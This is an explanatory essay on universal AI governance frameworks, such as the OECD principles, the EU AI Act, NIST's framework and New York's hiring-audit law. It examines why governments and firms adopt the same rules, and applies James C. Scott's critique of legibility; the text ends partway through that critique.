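# Universal governance frameworks for AI: why they are adopted and where they fail

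## What a universal AI governance framework is

An AI governance framework is a document that sets out how people should build, sell, use or supervise artificial intelligence. It can be a law, a treaty, a technical standard, a company policy or a list of principles. A universal framework is one set of rules or procedures intended to apply across countries, sectors, AI systems or periods with little local change. The number of governance documents is growing. Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to sort more than 950 documents in CSET's archive by topic. Only some of these documents have universal aims, but the best known are among them.

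Universal AI governance frameworks raise two questions. The first is why governments and companies in very different positions adopt much the same text. The second is whether adoption shows that someone can now find out what an AI developer or user is doing, judge it and stop it, or only that an organisation has signed or published something. The second question came up within days of the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, agreeing on a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The text opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the agency's 193 members include countries that carry out such surveillance.

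### Four ways of being universal

A framework can be universal across places, uses, kinds of AI system, or time. It can be universal in one of these ways and quite limited in another.

A framework can be open to countries worldwide without setting a single rule for everyone who uses AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written a convention on AI that countries anywhere in the world may join once it is in force. Canada, Japan and Uruguay have already signed. But the convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. In declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway promises to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promises to take "other appropriate measures" with respect to them.

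The clearest example of a framework meant to apply across uses is American. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, describes its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a hospital and a bank can work from the same text. NIST does not claim that the framework is also universal over time, but calls it a "living document" and is now rewriting it. Technology is one reason to rewrite it, and politics is another. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

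New York City's Local Law 144 covers many kinds of automated systems, but only when they are used for hiring and promotion in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies to any computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. This can include both simple statistical scores and large neural networks.

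The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, meant its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to be flexible enough to "stand the test of time", according to the background note. Four years later the OECD rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate text and images. In 2024 it revised the text again, adding among other things that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that misbehaves. The five principles remained, with somewhat longer headings. The recommendation therefore seems fairly durable at the level of "accountability" or "transparency", but much less so at the level of detail where a developer would need instructions. It also has not been adopted everywhere. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European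 Union.

UNESCO's recommendation probably comes closest to being universal in all four ways. It manages this by leaving the hard part to individual states, which are responsible for applying the text "at their level", according to Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021).

### The main kinds and their status in late 2026

Statements of principle are the oldest and most general kind. The OECD's statement has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding. The OECD calls its recommendations a "political commitment" and follows up only through a committee that reports on implementation. According to the OECD's *AI principles*, governments in more than 70 jurisdictions had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the principles by May 2023. This counts policies that governments reported,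 so it is weak evidence about what developers did. UNESCO's recommendation is also voluntary, and the agency is still helping states prepare for it. In February 2026, UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched an assessment of India's readiness (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*, 2026).

Voluntary management frameworks describe how an organisation should handle AI risks internally. NIST's version has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, while "map", "measure" and "manage" cover finding, assessing and treating the risks of particular systems. NIST has since added narrower supplements, including one on generative AI in July 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* status page records an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure such as power and water. The international counterpart is ISO/IEC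 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Any organisation in any industry can use it. ISO (2023) describes it as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Certification is therefore evidence about how a company runs its AI work, and only indirectly about any one model.

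General law binds everyone within a territory. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, bans nine practices outright, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Only part of the Act applies so far. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025 and the ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, in December 2026. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the supporting technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in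 October 2026. The standards bodies had published one of the standards by that month. Rules for CV-sorting and other listed uses now start in December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products in August 2028.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the European Union. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the treaty still needs all three member-state ratifications.

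A company safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and which safeguards it will add or which work it will halt if a model has them. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Such a policy applies to the company's models wherever they are used, but it doesn't cover other developers' models, and the company can rewrite it. These frameworks began as voluntary promises and have since started to be incorporated into law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose whether to sign, calls for signatories with the most capable models to write a framework and keep it current.

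Joint declarations are the quickest kind of framework to adopt. Countries at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration in February 2026, and 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it within about a week, according to Chronicle India's *Three More Nations Join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Council of Europe's convention took two years to receive a single ratification, presumably largely because of how much each agreement commits its signatories to do. Firms make similar pledges in the EU's AI Pact, where they volunteer to meet key duties of the AI Act.

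### Principles, standards, laws and checks

A principle names a value or an aim, such as fairness, and leaves open what would count as meeting it. A standard is more specific. The World Trade Organization's definition, which the Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022) reproduces, is a document from a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and "with which compliance is not mandatory". A law is mandatory. (Trade lawyers use the term "technical regulation" for mandatory rules about products.)

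A standard becomes binding on everyone under a regulation when that regulation cites it as a requirement. The EU links standards to law more loosely. When it publishes a reference to a "harmonised standard" in its Official Journal, products built to that standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. A company may choose another route, but then it has to make its own case that it complies. The lack of finished standards for the AI Act helped delay the law, because companies would have had legal duties and no agreed way of meeting them.

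Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, organisation or process meets stated requirements. Sometimes the maker can do the checking, and sometimes an outside body must. It includes testing, usually in a laboratory, and inspection, such as the regular checks on fire extinguishers described in ISO's *Conformity assessment*. It also includes certification, in which an independent body gives written assurance that something meets the requirements. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. Since July 2025 these bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which according to ISO (2025) sets out what they need to audit AI management systems competently.

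An audit examines records, systems or conduct against stated criteria, and its value depends heavily on those criteria. It may lead to a certificate, a published report or nothing at all. Enforcement is a public authority's response to a breach. The authority can investigate, issue orders, impose fines or take a product off the market. A private certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but this is a much weaker penalty because it matters only if customers or regulators care about the certificate.

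### Information, judgement and the power to act

Oversight capacity consists of information about what an AI developer or user is doing, the judgement to tell whether it is acceptable, and the power to make them change or stop it. Judgement requires both criteria and people competent to apply them. A framework can supply one of these three parts without the others. The New York hiring law is a good small example because state auditors have examined how the city enforces it.

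The law bars an employer in the city from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias in the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit centers on each group's "impact ratio", which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women on to interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

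The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that enforcement over the law's first two years had been "ineffective". These details come from DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on compliance.

One weakness was that the department relied on complaints to learn about violations. When state auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A harder problem is that a rejected applicant would rarely be in a position to know whether the law covered the tool, and so could hardly complain. Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, for instance whether the score counts for more than any other criterion, and that weighing happens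 inside the company.

The department also showed poor judgement when it reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted. It found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Some of these may not be actual violations, but the gap is hard to explain by missing information, since both teams reviewed the same published audits. According to the Comptroller, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

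Even better reviewers would have had narrow criteria to apply. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the same law, prefers the term "disparate impact audit" to "bias audit" because the calculation captures only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. A tool that screened out older or disabled applicants could still have perfect ratios. The power to act is also narrower than the fines suggest. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that commissions the audit, publishes a bad result and notifies candidates has complied with it, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

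The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to fix the routing of complaints, train staff to handle them, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. The city can do all of this without amending the law.

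## Why governments and companies adopt the same framework

A government or company may adopt a framework because it expects the framework to make AI safer. It may also want to work more easily with others, sell in a large market, look responsible, reduce its legal exposure, or join an agreement that would have failed with more precise wording. Usually several of these reasons apply at once. But different reasons should lead to differences in who adopts, when they adopt and what they change afterwards, which sometimes makes it possible to tell the reasons apart.

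### Coordination

A company that buys AI tools from twenty suppliers would rather read twenty risk reports in one format than in five. An auditor who has learned one standard can sell the same audit to many clients. In both cases the framework becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose ten companies must each choose between frameworks A and B. A framework is worth q + b × n to a company, where q is its value to a company that uses it alone, n is the number of other companies using it, and b is the benefit from each of them. If q is 4 for A and 7 for B, and b is 1 for both, every company is better off when all ten use B than when all ten use A.

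But A comes out first, and four companies adopt it before B exists. The fifth company would get 4 + 4 = 8 from A and 7 + 0 = 7 from B, so it picks A. The sixth compares 9 with 7, and A's lead keeps growing. Once all ten companies use A, each gets 4 + 9 = 13, though each would get 7 + 9 = 16 if they had all picked B.

A company that leaves A on its own drops from 13 to 7, so nobody wants to go first. If four leave together, they get 10 each, which is still a loss, but the six companies remaining on A now get only 9 each, and the next one to switch would get 11. The others follow, and everyone ends up with 16. Three companies would not be enough, because the remaining seven would get 10 whether they stayed or switched. Leaving the worse framework therefore takes either an unusually patient group or someone who can move several companies at once, such as a government or a very large customer.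 *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed more generally that small early events can decide which of two technologies wins, and that the winner can be the inferior one.

A framework with an early lead of n users beats a better newcomer when b × n exceeds the difference in quality. If b were 0.5 in the example, the four early users would add only 2 to A's value, and the fifth company would pick B. Lock-in is therefore plausible for audit standards and reporting formats, where b is probably large. It is much less plausible for declarations of principle, because one country gains little in practice when another signs the same list of values. NIST publishes "crosswalks", which match the steps of its framework to those of other standards. These weaken lock-in, because a company can use one framework and still give its customers roughly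 what they expect from another.

If coordination is the main cause, adoption should speed up as the number of users grows and should spread along supply chains. Late adopters should also care less than early ones about how good the framework is.

### Market access

A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules, and it may then find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions for it:

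- The market is so large that exporters cannot easily replace it.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them, above all by shutting them out of the market.
- The regulator prefers strict rules. A firm that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has no need to adjust to a lax one.
- The regulated activity cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay in Europe when product rules tighten, while capital can leave.
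- Firms cannot keep separate versions for separate markets, or it isn't worth the money. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Non-divisibility explains why firms follow EU rules outside the EU, while the other four conditions only explain why they comply inside it. The size of the EU market also differs by industry. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed the practices of Japanese and Korean manufacturers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in the EU.

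The effect is de facto when firms follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it, and de jure when other legislatures pass similar rules. According to Bradford, the first leads to the second because exporters who have already paid to comply want their domestic competitors to pay too, so they lobby for the same rules at home. The Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect* gives the example of American technology firms, which at first complained about the cost of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and later lobbied Congress to use it as a template.

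Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the draft AI Act and concluded that both forms were likely for parts of it. In their analysis, a firm first decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell one version worldwide or build a second version for everywhere else. A second version is expensive if the rules affect something early in development, because the firm then has to maintain two systems in parallel, but cheap if compliance means adding a notice at the start of a chat.

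So they expected some parts of the Act to spread beyond the EU more than others. Requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity seemed likely to spread with medical devices, some software for managing workers, and some legal technology. They seemed less likely to spread with credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional. They thought the bans were unlikely to have a de facto effect, since a ban removes a product from the EU but leaves firms free to sell it elsewhere.

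They were more cautious than Bradford about whether lobbying brings EU rules into foreign law, and found that this had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. They put more weight on governments copying the Act voluntarily and on the EU's influence in bodies such as ISO.

Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the AI Act fits the theory of the Brussels effect poorly. The most important argument is that AI applications are easier to split by country than internet platforms, whose value comes from connecting everyone. An AI application is more like a plug-in that users can swap for another, and a car maker or software firm can easily tailor it to each market. In addition, many large buyers are governments, which can write their own specifications.

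Crum also argues that the Act's contents are hard to copy. The GDPR built on well-established privacy law, whereas regulators are still unsure which AI risks matter most. The Act deals with this uncertainty mainly through procedure. It requires firms to run a risk-management system and document their choices, but leaves much of the substance to standards that others have to write. Its bans and its duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot are clearer, and Crum accepts that other countries may copy the bans.

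Another of Crum's points seems to me to cut the other way on inspection, so it deserves separate treatment.

 

Crum observes that AI firms partly want regulation, because customers trust a regulated product more. If so, a firm may advertise EU compliance in other markets, one of the reasons Siegmann and Anderljung gave for expecting the rules to spread.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because some requirements are easier than others to meet in one market only. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute about large general-purpose models. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making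 a separate model for each market would cost too much. These views can both be true, since a safeguard trained into a model would reach users in Kenya or Chile, but regulators there might not receive the risk assessment that would let them judge it.

So far there is little sign of the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments adopt laws like the EU's. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, along with two Peruvian laws that echo the EU's approach. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's had spent more than three years in the legislature by July 2026. South Korea passed an AI law, but CEPA points out that it uses the EU's terms on risk and transparency without requiring the same heavy checks before launch. Its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU's can reach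 7% of worldwide turnover. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

There is less evidence about firms. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is a weak test, since privacy policies wouldn't normally cover compliance with a law about AI risk.

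The EU has also weakened one of Bradford's conditions, the preference for strict rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (Wójtowicz, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider turn toward deregulation in EU economic policy. A company has little reason to redesign a hiring tool worldwide for a rule that does not yet apply in Europe. Crum's forecast about legislatures therefore looks better than Siegmann and Anderljung's, but the main test for firms cannot come before December 2027.

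### Legitimacy

Organisations also adopt structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called such expectations "myths", meaning widely shared beliefs about how to run things, which may or may not be true. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, even if the structure does not improve its daily work. It may keep the structure separate from that work, which sociologists call decoupling.

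*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as the state or a large customer. For example, a supplier might seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification because a bank will not buy from it otherwise. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an organisation that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, as when compliance officers who took the same courses recommend the same framework to different employers.

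These pressures produce different patterns of adoption. Under coercion, adoption should jump when the mandate arrives. Under mimicry, it should cluster after a prestigious organisation goes first. Under professional influence, it should spread among firms that share advisers or hire from the same pool. In all three cases, an organisation's own problems should poorly predict whether it adopts the framework.

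Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform meant hiring officials through examinations instead of political patronage. Where a state required it, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and a city's characteristics, such as its size and immigrant population, helped predict adoption in the early years but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were responding to their own needs, while late adopters did it because it had become expected of a modern city.

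Their theory implies this loss of predictive power, but the loss does not directly show anyone's motives. Late adopters might have had needs that the data did not capture, or the reform might have become easier to adopt once other cities had worked out the details.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, studied how more than 2,700 American hospitals used total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing the causes of poor work. Early adopters tended to tailor the methods to their own problems and became more efficient. Late adopters tended to take the standard version, which brought them legitimacy but smaller gains in efficiency. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, later questioned whether early and late adopters had such separate motives. They found that early hospital adopters wanted to look legitimate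 as well as to improve. The finding about tailoring is probably more useful for AI, because outsiders can check whether a company has adapted a framework to its own systems more easily than they can check its motives.

It is too early to repeat these studies for ISO/IEC 42001, which is only three years old. National AI strategies have a longer record. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded 74 of them. Of these, 71 supported national AI research and 68 endorsed ethical AI use, but only 23 had human rights goals and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. African strategies were especially close to the African Union's continental strategy. Emerging economies wrote more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, according to *AI policy*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of Stanford University's AI Index.

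This pattern fits the legitimacy account, in which an ethics chapter becomes something every serious strategy has. It also fits the simpler explanation that most governments want research and dislike unethical AI. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies not in English, so their sample could overstate how similar the world's strategies are.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored 56 national strategies on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services, and sorted them into four clusters. The clusters did not follow the familiar American, European and Chinese blocs. The United States was grouped with Bangladesh and Brazil, China with India and Japan, and Germany with Saudi Arabia. EU members were spread across all four clusters.

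However, Faveri and Bhasin recorded whether a theme appeared, while Antoine and Chalmers scored how much weight it received. Governments can include the same themes and still prioritize different ones. The clusters are only weak evidence against the idea that countries simply copy the nearest great power, because a strategy is not a law and one country's documents can differ from one another. Antoine and Chalmers note that a March 2026 American text would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

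### Legal protection and blame

Some laws reward companies for following a named framework. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their cybersecurity programme conformed to a recognised framework such as NIST's. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, named both NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in a comparable defence. The EU creates much the same incentive by presuming that products built to a harmonised standard comply with the law.

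Giving companies a legal defence for using a framework named in law can make a worse framework the rational choice. Suppose a company using the named framework has a 5% chance of a serious failure, which would cost it $2 million because the defence limits its liability. With a better framework that the law doesn't name, the chance is 3% but the failure would cost $10 million. The company's expected loss is $100,000 with the first framework and $300,000 with the second, so it picks the first, and the public faces a higher risk of failure.

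Managers can face the same incentive without any statute. If an AI system fails, an executive can more easily defend having used the same framework as every competitor than having chosen one on its merits. Companies can therefore be expected to favour frameworks named in law, keep careful records of following them, and be reluctant to depart from the text even where a departure would suit their systems better.

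Legislators still have good reasons to write these defences. A small company may not know what "reasonable care" requires for a language model, and it can find an answer in a named framework. The Texas defence also requires a company to look for its own violations, not just publish a policy. How well it works will depend on how closely courts examine whether a company "substantially complies".

### Vague wording

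People who disagree can sign the same text if each can interpret it in a way they accept. UNESCO's members could agree on a recommendation against mass surveillance partly because each state decides how to apply it. Fewer members would probably have agreed to more precise wording.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

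*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that agreement on high-level principles can hide political disagreement. Medicine has similar principles, but it also has a shared aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional penalties for doctors who ignore them. AI development had little of this. Two companies could both endorse fairness while one meant equal error rates across groups and the other meant ignoring group membership.

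The gap between wording and obligation persists in newer rules. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had provisions on at least three. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where a precise definition commits a government to the least.

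Vagueness can be useful because it gives negotiators a common vocabulary and lets a country with few regulators begin with general principles, and later texts can fill in the details. But it does not guarantee agreement. All EU member states and China supported a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, as Crum notes, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

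### When wide adoption is evidence that a framework works

Here, a framework "works" if it reduces harm from AI or gives someone a real ability to oversee AI. Adoption is evidence that a framework works only to the extent that governments and companies are more likely to adopt frameworks that work than ones that do not.

Suppose a framework is as likely to work as not, and a careful government adopts 80% of the frameworks that work and 20% of those that don't. If that government adopts the framework, the odds that it works rise to 4 to 1. If ten equally careful governments judge it independently and all adopt it, the odds rise to 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. But if nine of them copy the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. And if a company would adopt the framework whether or not it works, in order to enter a market, its adoption is no evidence that the framework works.

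Wide adoption is good evidence that a framework works if adopters can see its results, decide independently of one another, and easily drop it if it disappoints them. They also need to have put it into practice, since a government can sign a declaration without learning whether it works. Adopters of AI frameworks often cannot see the results. A safety policy meant to prevent a rare catastrophe can look successful for years even if it would not prevent one.

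Siegmann and Anderljung report that the EU's 1985 product liability directive influenced the law of more than a dozen other countries, although it had not led to significant litigation within the EU. The lack of litigation doesn't prove that the directive failed, since manufacturers may have made their products safer in response. But the countries that copied it cannot have done so because of a strong record in court.

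A rule may also work where it was written and fail elsewhere. Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* examined how the AI Act deals with nine kinds of deliberate misuse and found that it covers only one extensively, state surveillance and oppression. This is partly sensible, because other European laws deal with matters such as cyberattacks and content on large platforms. But a country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws.

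*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the Brussels effect began as a description of how rules spread and became a claim that Europe's rules deserve to spread. That is a fair warning about how people use the theory, but Bradford explicitly declined to discuss whether strict rules are efficient or desirable in the 2014 article. Market access can be decent evidence that firms changed their products, because they had to do so to keep selling, but it is little help in judging whether the change was worth making.

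The number of users is more informative when a framework's whole purpose is coordination. If regulators in different countries want to compare reports of AI incidents, a common form becomes more useful with each regulator that adopts it. The form may still not be the best one available. The ten companies that settled on framework A each got a benefit of 13 from it, but would have got 16 from B.

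## Legibility and high modernism: James C. Scott's argument

If all regulators use the same form for AI incidents, they can compare reports, but they may all miss what the form leaves out. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, studied this trade-off in the history of states. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he tried to explain why so many well-meant government schemes of the twentieth century went badly wrong.

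Scott's central term is legibility, which means how easy something is to count, compare and administer from a distance. In his 2010 essay *The Trouble with the View from Above*, he gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Local people can tell from either name where the road goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so a dispatcher who hears only that name doesn't know where to send an ambulance. State maps call the road Route 77, which carries no local knowledge but is clear to a stranger.

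### How German foresters made the forest fit the count

In the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from the crown's forests. They reduced each forest to one number, the revenue its timber and firewood could bring in each year.

Officials left most of the forest out of their count. Peasants used leaves as fodder and thatch, twigs as bedding and fence posts, bark and roots for medicine and tanning, and sap for resin. These uses brought the crown little or no money, so officials did not count them. They also ignored almost all the animals, except the large game that aristocrats hunted.

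Foresters estimated the timber by sorting trees into five size classes and treating a typical tree in each class as a cone, whose volume is one third of its base area times its height. A tree 30 metres tall and half a metre across at the base holds about 2 cubic metres. They then counted every tree in a representative section, multiplied the number in each class by the timber per tree, and added the results. With some assumptions about growth, they could draw up tables of how much to cut each year without running down the stock.

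After describing the forest, the foresters rebuilt it to make it easier to describe. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine, in straight rows of the same age. Work crews could now follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs.

The new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, and German forestry became the world standard. Then growth declined. Scott argues that the planted trees had been living off soil built up by the old forest. By removing undergrowth and dead wood, foresters had also driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that help renew soil. Trees of one species and age were also more vulnerable to disease and storms. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30% after two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott also mentions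 the word *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", but Germans mostly used it in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution, so it is weak evidence about soil.

Officials who looked only at timber yields would have had no warning of the decline for decades. Even if they had foreseen it, they could have considered the plantations a good investment, because a treasury that discounts future income at 3% a year values 100 thalers a century from now at about 5 thalers today. The peasants lost their fodder and medicines much sooner, but the accounts had never included those.

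### The door and window tax and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an overseer uses in place of the thing they care about. In the 1790s, French officials began to tax houses by the number of doors and windows, as a proxy for size. Larger houses generally had more openings, and an assessor could count them from outside. But peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which, according to Scott, damaged the health of the rural population for more than a century.

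Suppose houses have one opening for every 10 square metres of floor, so a house with 12 openings has 120 square metres. If the owner bricks up four of them, the assessor will think the house has only 80 square metres. The state can recover the lost revenue by raising the tax per opening by half, since 8 × 1.5 = 12. But it still underestimates the house's size, and the owner now has more reason to brick up another window.

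This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The popular form of this claim is too strong, because how far a measure degrades depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it stands for. Owners could easily brick up windows to reduce a window tax. A tax on the length of a house's outer walls would have been harder to avoid, because an owner would usually have had to build a smaller house. The same test applies to AI laws that use training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be.

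Scott's argument also applies to New York City's hiring law. If a tool's impact ratio for women is 0.8, meaning it passes women at 80% of the rate for men, the employer could set the tool to pass both at the same rate and then reject the additional women after their interviews. The published audit would show a ratio of 1, but the employer would hire no more women than before.

### Practical knowledge

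Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill and local knowledge that people gain by doing something and find hard to write down as rules. *Scott's social imagination* (2010) traces this part of the theory to his research in Malaysia, where he came to respect what peasants knew.

In one of the book's examples, red ants had infested a mango tree in a Malaysian village. An elderly villager knew that small black ants, which do not harm mangoes, lay their eggs in the curled fronds of the nipah palm. He put out fronds, waited until they were full of eggs, and leaned them against the tree when the eggs were about to hatch. The black ants drove out the red ones. A manual could describe this method, but one covering every fruit tree in the country probably wouldn't, and the advice would be useless where no nipah palms grow.

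People who work with AI systems can learn similar things. A nurse who uses a triage tool every night might notice that it underrates the urgency of patients who have trouble describing their pain. The hospital's risk report could fully follow a recognised framework and still omit this problem if nobody asked the nurse.

Practical knowledge works best when people repeat a task and quickly see the results. The villager in Scott's example soon knew which ants had won. Nobody has this kind of experience with a catastrophe that has never happened. The case for relying on local knowledge is therefore much stronger for hiring tools and hospital software than for the most extreme risks from advanced models, where overseers have to rely more on theory, tests and smaller incidents.

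### Four conditions for disaster

Scott does not think that simplification is enough to cause a disaster. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014), he calls state simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft" and says that citizenship and social welfare depend on them. The worst cases combine four conditions. All four are "necessary for a full-fledged disaster", according to the part of his introduction that Nat Eliason excerpts:

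- Administrative simplification, in which the state orders nature and society into categories it can count and manage.
- High-modernist belief, meaning strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above by scientific plan.
- An authoritarian state that is willing and able to impose the plan.
- A society too weak to resist it.

One of Scott's main examples is Tanzania, where Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Officials regarded scattered farms as backward and wanted farmers to live near roads, schools and clinics, where the state could serve and supervise them. They used force against people who would not move, and the farmers had no organisation strong enough to stop the campaign. Many new villages were far from the land their inhabitants knew how to farm. Food production fell, although drought was partly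 to blame.

In 1427 Florence tried to record the names, wealth, homes and land of everyone it ruled. A third of households in the city itself declared a second name, but only a tenth in the countryside did. Scott attributes the project's failure largely to foot-dragging and resistance. Florence wanted to simplify but could not get its subjects to cooperate, so the result was a poor census rather than a disaster.

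### The argument and its critics

Scott's argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can govern many people from a distance only by simplifying, so it records the few things that serve its purposes.
2. What it leaves out includes local knowledge and arrangements that people depend on.
3. When it reshapes society to fit its records, it destroys some of this knowledge and some of these arrangements, and its schemes fail without them.
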